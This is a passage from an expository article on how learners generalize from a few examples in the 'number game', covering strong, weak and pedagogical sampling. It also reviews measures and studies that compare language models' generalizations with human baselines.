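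The original groups were small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the study five times, four times online and once in person. All five results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. Combined with the two original experiments, they gave an effect size of 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.78), which means the odds of generalizing broadly were about 2.6 times as high when learners picked the examples themselves. The original estimate for adults was 1.49 (0.01 to 2.97), which would make the odds about 15 times as high.

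Lewis and Frank recruited 1,185 people and analysed the answers of 803. They excluded, among others, learners who picked an object from outside the narrow category. Some of these learners may have been testing a broader meaning, so excluding them could have made the difference between the groups look smaller. The replications are still good evidence that the source of the examples matters, but its influence is moderate and many people don't follow the pattern.

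Infants also seem to take the source into account. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested infants aged about 15 months. An adult took blue balls from a box and squeezed them to make them squeak. The researchers then gave the infant a yellow ball and observed whether the infant squeezed it too. The box held mostly blue balls for some infants and mostly yellow balls for others.

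The mixture matters because it determines how surprising the sample is. Suppose a quarter of the balls are blue and the adult picks only balls that squeak. If every ball squeaks, the chance of drawing three blue ones is (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64. If only the blue balls squeak, the adult is certain to draw three blue ones. The sample therefore favors "only blue balls squeak" by 64 to 1. If three quarters of the balls are blue, the same sample favors it by only 2.4 to 1. Under weak sampling, the adult would pick without regard to squeaking, so the sample would favor neither possibility, whatever the mixture.

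Infants were less willing to squeeze the yellow ball when the three blue balls came from a mostly yellow box. When nothing indicated how the adult was choosing, the infants generalized as strong sampling predicts. When the adult's behavior clearly suggested either strong or weak sampling, the infants' generalizations changed to match.

### Differences between people

Navarro, Dry and Lee model each person's assumption as a mixture of strong and weak sampling. Let θ be the probability, in that person's view, that any one example came from the concept, with 1 − θ the probability that it came from the whole range of items. In the number game, the likelihood of each example under a rule that contains it is then

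θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/100.

The next table shows how θ affects the odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" if both rules start out equally plausible.

| θ | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 674 to 1 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 7 to 1 | 2,603 to 1 |

Navarro, Dry and Lee found that people differ greatly in what they assume about how the examples were chosen. Given this, Lewis and Frank call the strength and consistency of Xu and Tenenbaum's original result somewhat surprising.

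The table suggests that these differences matter most when there are few examples. After four powers of two, a person with a θ of 0.1 and one with a θ of 1 would both reject 20, but after only one, they could reasonably give different answers. When people in a human baseline disagree after seeing one or two numbers, some of them may find the same rules plausible but assume different things about how the numbers were chosen.

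### Examples chosen in order to teach

A teacher usually chooses examples more carefully than strong sampling assumes. In Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's (2014) model of *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher favors examples that will strengthen the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis. A learner who expects this can draw conclusions from the examples the teacher left out.

A villager who wanted to teach the visitor that "fep" means "dog" would include a terrier or a poodle rather than show three Dalmatians. Suppose the villager chooses each possible set of three feps with a probability proportional to how strongly it would make a learner believe the right meaning, and the learner only rules out meanings that don't fit. Three Dalmatians would leave this learner undecided between the two meanings, while any set with another kind of dog would rule out "Dalmatian". A villager who means "dog"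 is therefore half as likely to choose any particular set of three Dalmatians as any other set. The odds for "Dalmatian" after three Dalmatians rise from 64 to 1 under strong sampling to 127 to 1. If the learner expects the villager to choose this way, and the villager takes that into account, the odds rise to about 8,000 to 1.

Strong and pedagogical sampling often lead to the same conclusion, and researchers don't always distinguish between them. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019) notes that they lead to different inferences in some settings, although the difference isn't crucial for the effect it examines.

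Assuming that a teacher chose the examples can also mislead a learner. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied how preschool children explored a toy after seeing one of its functions. Children found fewer of the other functions when a knowledgeable teacher had demonstrated the first one than when someone had seemed to discover it by accident. The children apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them any other functions.

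Someone who writes demonstrations for a language model is usually in the position of a teacher. They know the intended rule, want the model to follow it and have room for only a few examples, so it makes sense to choose clear ones and leave out any that would mislead. Suppose a developer wants a model to flag urgent customer messages and gives it three examples, all about failed payments. If the developer picked them to illustrate the rule, the rule is probably about failed payments. But if the developer just labelled the first three messages in the inbox on a day when the payment system was down, "urgent" could cover much more.

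The prompt may look identical in both cases, so the model's answer depends on whether it generalizes as if sampling were strong or weak. A model that generalized as if sampling were weak would make no use of the developer's selection. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, so the developer would have to state the rule or include a message that the rule rejects. The wording of the prompt can also indicate where the examples came from. For instance, when Padmanabhan and colleagues tell a model that a program produced certain numbers, they imply that the numbers came from the concept.

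A model that treated every writer as a careful teacher would make different mistakes. If someone thinking of even numbers carelessly wrote 2, 4 and 8, the model would infer "powers of two". Adding 22 to the examples would prevent this.

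## Measuring whether a model errs where people err

Two models might get the same number of answers right but make different mistakes. This could happen if one ignores where its examples came from and the other assumes that every writer chose them carefully to teach the rule. Researchers therefore need more than a model's total score to tell whether it generalizes as people do.

A model can resemble people in its accuracy, in the items it gets wrong or in the spread of its answers. If a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, their accuracy is equal, but the model's 20 errors may all fall on questions the person found easy. If 60 percent of people accept a number as fitting a rule and a model accepts it in every run, the model gives the majority's answer but doesn't reproduce the disagreement among people.

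### Errors on the same items

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced *error consistency*, which measures how far two respondents are right and wrong on the same questions, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the respondents are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

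c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two respondents who are each right on 80 percent of items would, by chance, both be right on 64 percent and both be wrong on 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The next table shows what different kappa values mean for two such respondents answering 100 questions.

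| Errors they share, out of 20 each | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Kappa can only be high if the two accuracies are similar. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 60 correctly, they agree on at most 65, even if the person misses all five questions the model misses. Kappa is then no higher than 0.15. A low value can therefore mean that one respondent is much more accurate than the other.

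Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks. Some of the test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, the average kappa between two people was 0.33, while the kappa between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.07. CORnet-S, which its developers had described as the best current model of part of the primate visual system, did no better. The kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks' errors resembled each other far more than they resembled people's.

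A low kappa between respondents of similar accuracy is good evidence that they use different procedures. A high kappa is weaker evidence that they use similar ones, because different procedures can lead to the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same sorted list by different steps.

### Comparing answers without a key

Measuring error consistency requires an answer key, and ambiguous examples don't determine one. A researcher could use the intended rule as the key, but the result would then depend heavily on which rule was intended, even if the respondents' answers stayed the same. Suppose two respondents give the same answer to 90 of 100 yes/no questions, and each is right on five of the other ten. If the intended rule makes 75 of the shared answers right, both score 80 and kappa is 0.69. If a different rule makes all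 90 right, both score 95 and kappa is −0.05.

The alternative is to compare the answers themselves, which doesn't require deciding which ones are correct. For each item, the researcher compares the share of people who gave each answer, or their average rating, with the same figure for the model.

One common measure is R², which was also used to show how well Tenenbaum's model fitted people's ratings. Here it is the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's, and it equals 1 if a straight line relates them exactly. Suppose 90, 50 and 10 percent of people accept three numbers, and a model accepts the same numbers in 60, 50 and 40 percent of its runs. R² is 1, although the model is much less decisive than people. It would also be 1 if the model accepted the numbers in 10, 50 and 90 percent of its runs, the reverse of people's answers, because squaring removes the minus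 sign. R² should therefore be used with a check on the direction of the correlation and a second measure that compares the percentages directly.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is such a measure. Imagine mixing people's answers to an item with an equal number of the model's and drawing one at random. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that this answer gives about whether a person or the model produced it. It is 0 if both answer in the same proportions and 1 if they never give the same answer. For distributions P and Q with average M, the formula is

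JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. If 60 percent of people accept a number, a model that accepts it in 70 percent of its runs has a divergence of 0.008, and a model that always accepts it has a divergence of 0.24. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the *earth mover's distance* instead, which is how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

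Even a perfect model wouldn't match a human baseline exactly, because averages from a sample of people contain sampling error. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by calculating *split-half reliability*. They divide the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. Averages from half the participants are noisier than those from the whole group, so researchers usually apply the Spearman–Brown correction, which turns a correlation of r between the halves into 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.89, which corresponds to an R² of 0.79, roughly how well a second group of the same size would predict the first. A model that knew the true averages could reach an R² of 0.89, because only the human side of the comparison would contain sampling error.

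### Fifty models on 258 experiments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *COGGYM* to compare people and language models on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments, 91 with text, 82 with images and 85 with video, cover everyday reasoning about topics such as physical events, other people's beliefs, blame and the meaning of words. The CogGym framework uses a single specification for each experiment to generate both a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the specification, and a researcher checks the result against the original experiment.

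The team tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and ran each model ten times on every item. They calculated R² for each experiment and averaged the results. In the table, a higher R² and a lower divergence mean a closer match to people.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| R², average of all models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
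| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Divergence, random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Divergence, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Divergence, human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² for all three kinds of material. The human reference is the corrected split-half reliability, which can be computed only for experiments with enough individual answers per item, so it covers fewer experiments than the models' scores. On the 179 experiments it covers, the best R² for text was almost unchanged at 0.60, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² for video was only 0.23. The gap between models and people on video is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

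Averages also don't show how much the fit varied between experiments. The same model could fit one experiment almost perfectly and another hardly at all, sometimes within a single paper. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the task than on the particular model.

Larger models matched people better. Among models with a published number of parameters (weights), the logarithm of that number correlated with R² at 0.81 for both text and video, and slightly less for images. Within the Qwen3.5 family, R² on text rose from 0.12 at 2 billion parameters to 0.49 at 35 billion. Newer models also did better overall, but they tend to be larger. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, release date made no detectable difference for text or images, and only a small one for video.

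Progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and coding over the same two years. On text, GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 and the older GPT-4o 0.52, although GPT-5.2 was clearly better on images. The team suggests that training works better in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check answers, than for judgments that have no correct answer.

#### Could the low fit have another explanation?

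A poor fit could also come from errors in converting the experiments or from unreliable human data. To test this, the team repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments on CogGym with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original averages, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversions therefore preserved most of what the original studies had found.

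For these experiments at least, 0.84 is probably a fairer target for a model than 0.93, because split-half reliability compares people who took part in the same study, whereas a replication uses new people at a different time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the original participants slightly better than the new ones did in three of the 15 experiments. A few large failures account for much of its low average. On one video experiment, for example, it scored 0.15 and the new participants scored 0.82.

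Models may also have seen the test material during training, a problem called contamination. To check for this, the team removed identifying details from 175 experiments and asked models to name the papers from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not fit people's answers significantly better on the experiments whose titles they came closer to recalling. This test could miss a model that had learned a study's results but not its title. But such contamination would most likely make a model's answers more like people's, so it can't easily explain why the fit is low.

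Wu and colleagues argue that being better at the task does not explain why a model's answers differ from people's. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people were right 79 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs (r = 0.72, 95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.93). If superior ability were making its answers less like people's, this correlation should be negative.

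This argument is convincing for the 11 experiments but has little bearing on the other 247. Many of those involve judgments with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so "better than people" may have no clear meaning. The number game falls between these cases. It has no answer key, but a respondent can apply the size principle more or less consistently, and a model that applied it more consistently than people do would fit human responses less well.

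### Giving both sides the same task

A comparison can also mislead when people and models face different tasks. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe such a case in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. However, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

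Adding examples is riskier when the task is to choose between rules. Practice items show a respondent how to answer, but they also suggest which rules to expect. Practice rounds about multiples of five and multiples of seven, for example, give a model good reason to favor a mathematical rule in the next round. Its answers would then not be comparable with those of people who saw no such rounds. People and models therefore need the same practice items as well as the same amount of practice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends more generally that people and AI systems have the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools.

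### Performance and competence

Identical conditions can still be unfair if they create difficulties for only one side. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Infants, for example, know something about how objects fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

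Firestone discusses several differences between people and image-recognition networks that shrank when researchers removed an obstacle of this kind. For example, networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never do this spontaneously, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people chose the networks' labels more often than chance.

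In other cases, researchers fixed the problem by handicapping the machine or changing its task. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers first passed the pictures through a simulated human retina, the changes that still fooled the networks also tended to fool people who saw the pictures briefly. In another study, people's recognition of cropped images dropped sharply below a certain size, while networks' recognition declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit human vision, and networks showed the same sharp drop with crops chosen to suit them.

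Some differences remain after such adjustments. The networks in one study could barely learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. People needed about six examples to learn one of these problems, but the best network still performed near chance after a million. Firestone finds no obvious handicap that could explain this, so he treats it as a difference in competence.

The answer format that a test requires is often an obstacle for language models. A researcher can show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to understand a question about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a model unable to answer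 in the required format may still show the relevant ability through the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that demanding test formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, most of all for models with few parameters and little training data. CogGym's prompts require every answer in JSON, a structured data format, so small models may have matched people poorly partly because they struggled with the instructions or the format. The effect of model size on R² could then overstate how much more closely larger models' judgments resemble people's.

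In the number game, a model's probabilities also show how strongly it favors an answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 is almost undecided, but it may answer "yes" every time if the software always picks the most probable answer.

### Repeated runs of one model

Running one model ten times is more like asking one person the same question ten times than asking ten people, though researchers often treat the runs as different people. The runs share the same weights and usually the same prompt, in which case they differ only through random choices in generating the text. People differ in whether they assume strong sampling and in how quickly, if ever, they notice powers of two.

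CogGym found that, on typical items, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 percent as much as people's did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent and those of a Claude Opus model 10 percent. On one number-game item, three leading models all gave the same answer in every run, while most people gave the opposite one. More runs don't help, since Gemma 4 26B's R² on text stayed between 0.48 and 0.49 when the team increased its runs from five to 50.

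To measure divergence, the team therefore asked each model to estimate how a group of human participants would respond, instead of collecting repeated answers from the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text, the median divergence was 0.11 with estimates and 0.29 with ten repeated runs. Random answers averaged 0.28, so by this measure the repeated runs were about as far from the spread of people's answers as random guessing.

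These methods measure different things, since a model may correctly predict that 40 percent of people will reject a number and still accept it every time itself. The model's estimates of people's answers are useful for simulating a survey, but its own answers matter more to someone who gives it a few examples and needs it to continue the pattern. The divergences in the table of CogGym's results come from estimates, so they provide little evidence about whether models' own answers are divided where people's are.

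### Who the people are

The human data in these comparisons usually come from people who were easy to recruit. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which turns published experiments into tests for AI agents, acknowledges that its data come mainly from university students in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and warns against treating agreement with them as agreement with people everywhere. The same caution applies to the original number game, whose participants came from the MIT community. They may recognize powers of two more readily than most adults, so a model that matched them perfectly might not match a wider group.

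Burnell and colleagues recommend a large sample of adults who represent the wider population and have completed at least secondary school. Many baselines fall well short of this. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of cognitive tests for language models, for example, uses 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers.

*PICon* (2026), a method for testing whether AI-simulated characters answer consistently, chose its sample size more carefully. Its human baseline grew in five waves from 20 people to 63, and recruitment stopped once the averages had settled. From the second wave of recruits onward, the averages stayed within about one standard error of their final values. But participants came through *snowball sampling*, in which existing participants recruit others, often people they know. An average can settle quickly in a group of similar people and still be wrong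 for everyone else, and the paper acknowledges that this sampling method limits how representative the baseline is.

The conditions under which people answer matter too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, how they were recruited, their qualifications and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI test. These details would be just as useful for experiments on generalization.

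It is now especially important to know whether participants had access to AI tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected online answers from 424 people, drawn from a pool with experience of evaluating AI models, and allowed them to use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. That may be sensible in a study of how people and AI systems work together, but in a baseline for the number game it would make people and models look more alike than they are, because some of the human answers would come from a model.

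## Language models and people in the number game

The large number-game dataset contains answers from 606 people, collected by 2016, years before a chatbot could have helped them. Two studies from 2025 gave language models the same example sets, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models without help showed little preference for the narrowest rule that fits the examples. In the other, the main model accepted fewer numbers than any ordinary rule would allow. After a single example, it accepted hardly any other number.

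### Preference for the narrowest rule

Padmanabhan and colleagues (April 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used the 146 example sets that fit at least two rules on their list and, after each set, asked about every number from 1 to 100. They always used the model's most probable output, so each question has one answer per model and prompt.

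They compared three prompts. The plain prompt, which comes from the human experiment, gives some numbers that a computer program has produced, followed by the question of whether it will also produce another. The chain-of-thought prompt adds two solved questions before this one. In the first, the program has produced 36, 21, 75 and 84, and the sample answer is that it will also produce 24 because it seems to be producing multiples of three. The knowledge prompt instead lists the mathematical properties of every number involved, for example that 96 is even, ends in 6 and is divisible by 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12.

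The table shows how often each model answered yes. A majority of people answered yes to 24 percent of the same questions, and a Bayesian model with the size principle answered yes to 12 percent.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Knowledge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
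| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

In Padmanabhan and colleagues' figures, only Llama-3-8B and, barely, Mistral-7B mostly answered yes to the plain prompt, although the researchers write that models generally did. GPT-3.5 almost always answered no, perhaps partly because the researchers counted replies such as "impossible to predict" as no. People didn't have that option because they had to choose between yes and no. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Llama-3-8B said yes too often with the plain prompt but not with the knowledge prompt.

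The main question was whether the accepted numbers matched the smallest rule that fits the examples, and whether the match improved with more examples, as the size principle predicts. People favored the smallest rule more strongly as they saw more examples, though less consistently than the Bayesian model, which almost always favored it. With the plain prompt, most language models did no better than a system that answers at random or one that always says yes, and more examples made little difference. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

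With the knowledge prompt, however, GPT-4o's preference for the smallest rule rose with the number of examples about as much as people's did. The chain-of-thought prompt produced a similar trend. The other four models were less consistent. Llama-3-8B, for instance, answered yes about as often as people when given the list of properties, but its preference for the smallest rule on numbers remained weaker.

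Poor arithmetic could explain some of these failures, so the researchers asked the models directly about individual numbers ("Is 2 an even number?") and whole sets ("Are all the numbers in the set [16, 32] divisible by 4?"). They scored the answers with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. On individual numbers, Mistral-7B scored 0.38, Llama-3-8B 0.47, Gemma-2-9B 0.68, GPT-3.5 0.71 and GPT-4o 0.98. Llama-3-8B scored zero on both squares and cubes, so it was unlikely to prefer "squares" to a broader rule.

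GPT-4o did know the properties, but with the plain prompt it still showed little preference for the smallest rule. Across the five models, the researchers found no relation between knowledge of the properties and this preference. They conclude that models can narrow down the rules once a prompt makes the candidates explicit, but don't generate those candidates unprompted. This is plausible for GPT-4o, although the study's scoring method makes the evidence weaker than it appears.

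### How the score treats different answers

To find out which rule a model's answers match best, Padmanabhan and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each rule that fits the examples:

F1 = 2 × (accepted numbers that satisfy the rule) / (all accepted numbers + all numbers that satisfy the rule).

The rule with the highest score counts as the preferred one. Four rules on the list still fit after the examples 8 and 16. The next table gives the scores for four imaginary respondents.

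| Numbers accepted after 8 and 16 | Powers of two (7) | Multiples of eight (12) | Multiples of four (25) | Even numbers (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All powers of two | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Only 8 and 16 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Every number from 1 to 100 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Every number from 6 to 18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The respondent who accepts only 8 and 16 hasn't generalized at all, but is scored as preferring the smallest rule. The one who accepts everything appears to prefer "even numbers", although half of the numbers accepted are odd. The researchers therefore also report the F1 score for the smallest rule itself, which is low in both cases. The two measures can differ, as they did for GPT-3.5 with the knowledge prompt. Its answers strongly favored the smallest rule over its rivals, but its F1 score for that rule rose much less with extra examples.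 It answered yes to only 7 percent of the questions, so it may often have accepted little beyond the examples.

The last row shows someone generalizing by similarity. Accepting the numbers around 8 and 16 is a normal human response, but the list of 33 rules contains no intervals, so the score can only compare this answer with mathematical rules. The answer fits none of them well, though it fits "even numbers" slightly better than the rest. The score therefore shows a weak preference for "even numbers", the broadest rule, even though the person did not have that rule in mind.

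Leaving out intervals also affects the choice of example sets. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20, which produced the clearest similarity-based generalization in Tenenbaum's study, fit none of the 33 rules, so the requirement that a set fit at least two would exclude them. The 109 sets that the researchers dropped from the original 255 must include those that fit no mathematical rule, where people can do little except judge by closeness. Even on the remaining sets, people accepted twice as many numbers as the Bayesian model, which also had no intervals. Similarity-based or careless answers could account for some of that difference.

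Under the knowledge prompt, GPT-4o therefore closely matches people in one aspect of their behavior, the preference for narrow mathematical rules. The match is also between averages, so GPT-4o could accept 25 percent of the numbers and favor the smallest rule about as often as people do, but still accept different numbers from people on many sets.

With the knowledge prompt, a model could also use a simpler strategy, accepting a number only if it has every listed property that the examples share. This requires no assumption about sampling and no comparison of rule sizes. After 96 alone, the strategy accepts only 96, since no other number up to 100 has all seven of its listed properties. The smallest rule that fits 96 is "multiples of 12", which has eight members, so the strategy's F1 score against that rule is 0.22. The only listed properties that 64 and 96 share are being even, divisible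 by four and divisible by eight. After these two examples, the strategy accepts the multiples of eight, which is the smallest rule that fits both, and the F1 score is 1. The size principle also predicts that the score will rise with a second example, but this strategy only compares lists of properties.

A stricter test would use examples for which the two procedures disagree. After the single example 43, the listed properties would be odd, prime and ending in 3. A model that compared lists would accept only primes that end in 3, such as 13 and 23, while one that used the smallest rule on the list, "ends in 3", would also accept 33 and 63.

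### Generalizing from one example

Bazigaran and Sohn (December 2025) focused on o1-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. They used all 255 example sets, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and ran each question ten times, for a total of 255,000 answers. They compared the share of runs that accepted each number with the share of people who did. Comparing shares takes account of a number that only a third of people accept, which a majority vote would count as rejected.

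People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given only 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. People accepted some numbers close to the example and some that share a mathematical property with it, such as other multiples of five. The Bayesian model produced the same mixture.

With two examples, the result depended on how far apart they were. After 10 and 3, people were gradually less likely to accept numbers farther from the examples, as they are when they generalize by similarity. After 70 and 15, people, o1-mini and the Bayesian model all picked out a mathematical rule. The distance matters because it sets the size of the shortest interval that contains both examples. For 15 and 70, that interval has 56 members, but there are only 20 multiples of five, so the size principle favors the multiples by (56/20)^2, or about 8 to 1. For 3 and 10, the interval has only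 eight members, and none of Tenenbaum's mathematical hypotheses contains both numbers.

By three examples, everyone's answers mostly followed rules. Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini's answers moved closer to the Bayesian model's as the number of examples grew. With four examples, they were about as far from the Bayesian model's answers as people's were. The distance for people hardly changed with the number of examples. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini can find the rules but needs more examples.

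Their other models showed less structure. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to generalize beyond the examples. A GPT-4o model (the main text names GPT-4o, the appendix GPT-4o-mini) generalized to some extent, and its answers suggested several concepts. When the software picked the most probable answer, Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly all numbers and sometimes none. Its answers were less extreme when the software allowed more randomness. Padmanabhan and colleagues had used different prompts and found the same tendency to accept, with Llama-3-8B answering yes to 85 percent of their questions.

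### Removing parts of the Bayesian model

Bazigaran and Sohn altered the Bayesian model one component at a time to find out where the difference between people and o1-mini comes from. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how closely each version matched the answers from people and from o1-mini. A lower value means a closer match. They calculated it once for each example set, so the values aren't comparable with CogGym's, which apply to single items.

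| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, settings tuned to each set of answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last two versions drop hypothesis averaging. One picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior and answers yes to all its members and no to everything else. The other also ignores the prior, so it always picks the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples. Both match people's answers poorly, as a similar version did in Tenenbaum's original study.

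For o1-mini, the version of the Bayesian model that always picks the smallest hypothesis fits best. Bazigaran and Sohn infer that o1-mini relies on maximum likelihood, and suggest that it may not consider several hypotheses at once because of limited memory. Their data support a more modest conclusion, because much of the improvement in fit came from sets with only one example. The hypotheses include intervals with a single member, so after 43 the smallest one is the number 43 alone, and this version of the Bayesian model rejects every other number, as o1-mini does. Any procedure that rejects new numbers until there is clear evidence for a rule would give the same answers without calculating a likelihood.

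The same problem affects the finding that o1-mini has a stronger preference for rules. Bazigaran and Sohn estimated λ, the share of prior probability that goes to mathematical rules, at 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. A λ of 1 removes all intervals, including the one that contains only 43. The smallest remaining rule is "ends in 3", with ten members, so the full model tuned to o1-mini can't reproduce its most distinctive behavior. "Only rules" and "always the smallest hypothesis" are therefore conflicting descriptions of o1-mini, and the second fits better (0.42 against 0.49). O1-mini's answers after close examples are better and more direct evidence that it makes less use of similarity, because they lack the gradual decline seen in people's answers.

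The human value of 0.9 means that people also relied mainly on rules in this dataset. The dataset's example sets all come from mathematical concepts, whereas Tenenbaum deliberately included sets of close numbers with no obvious rule. The value might be lower for a different selection of example sets.

#### Do people need the size principle?

In the table, the Bayesian model with standard settings fits people slightly better without the size principle (0.33) than with it (0.36). This is awkward for the standard account of human generalization, and it differs from Tenenbaum's study, where removing the size principle made the fit clearly worse.

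The difference is small but probably not noise, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.01. Its cause is less clear. Tuning the full model lowered its divergence from people to 0.30, the best fit in the table. But the table has no tuned model without the size principle, so we can't tell which would fit better if both were tuned.

The priors also differ. Tenenbaum's favored intervals of intermediate length over very short or very long ones, while Bazigaran and Sohn gave every interval the same prior. A likelihood that does well with one prior may do worse with another. This is an example of the problem Bowers and Davis raised, that a good fit is weak evidence for any single component of a Bayesian model.

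The version without the size principle is unlikely to have done better on sets such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. With equal priors within each group and λ at 0.5, it gives 20 a probability of about 0.6 of belonging, because "even numbers" and the long intervals that contain all four examples remain plausible. Tenenbaum's participants were nearly certain that 20 didn't belong. If people in the larger dataset responded similarly, this version's advantage must come from other sets, perhaps those with one or two examples, where the size principle has little effect and people's answers vary more.

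Careless answers may also contribute. When about ten people judge each number, a single accidental yes raises the share of acceptances by 0.1. The full model gives many numbers a probability close to zero, so a model that retains broad hypotheses fits these accidental answers better, even if nobody had a broad hypothesis in mind. The tuned model allows for careless answers with a parameter α. For examples that a hypothesis contains, α enters the likelihood the same way as θ in Navarro, Dry and Lee's mixture of strong and weak sampling, but Bazigaran and Sohn interpret it differently. They call 1 − α the lapse rate, the probability of an answer unconnected to any concept, and estimate it at 0.15 for people and 0 for o1-mini. In their model, a number outside a hypothesis has a probability of 1 − α of being accepted.

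At an α of 0.85, the size principle is nearly as strong as before. After four powers of two, the odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" are about 1,950 to 1 instead of 2,603 to 1. The parameter probably matters mainly because it allows a 15 percent chance of accepting numbers that the rule excludes. That fits carelessness better than a widespread assumption of weak sampling, but the same parameter controls both effects, so it can't separate the two explanations.

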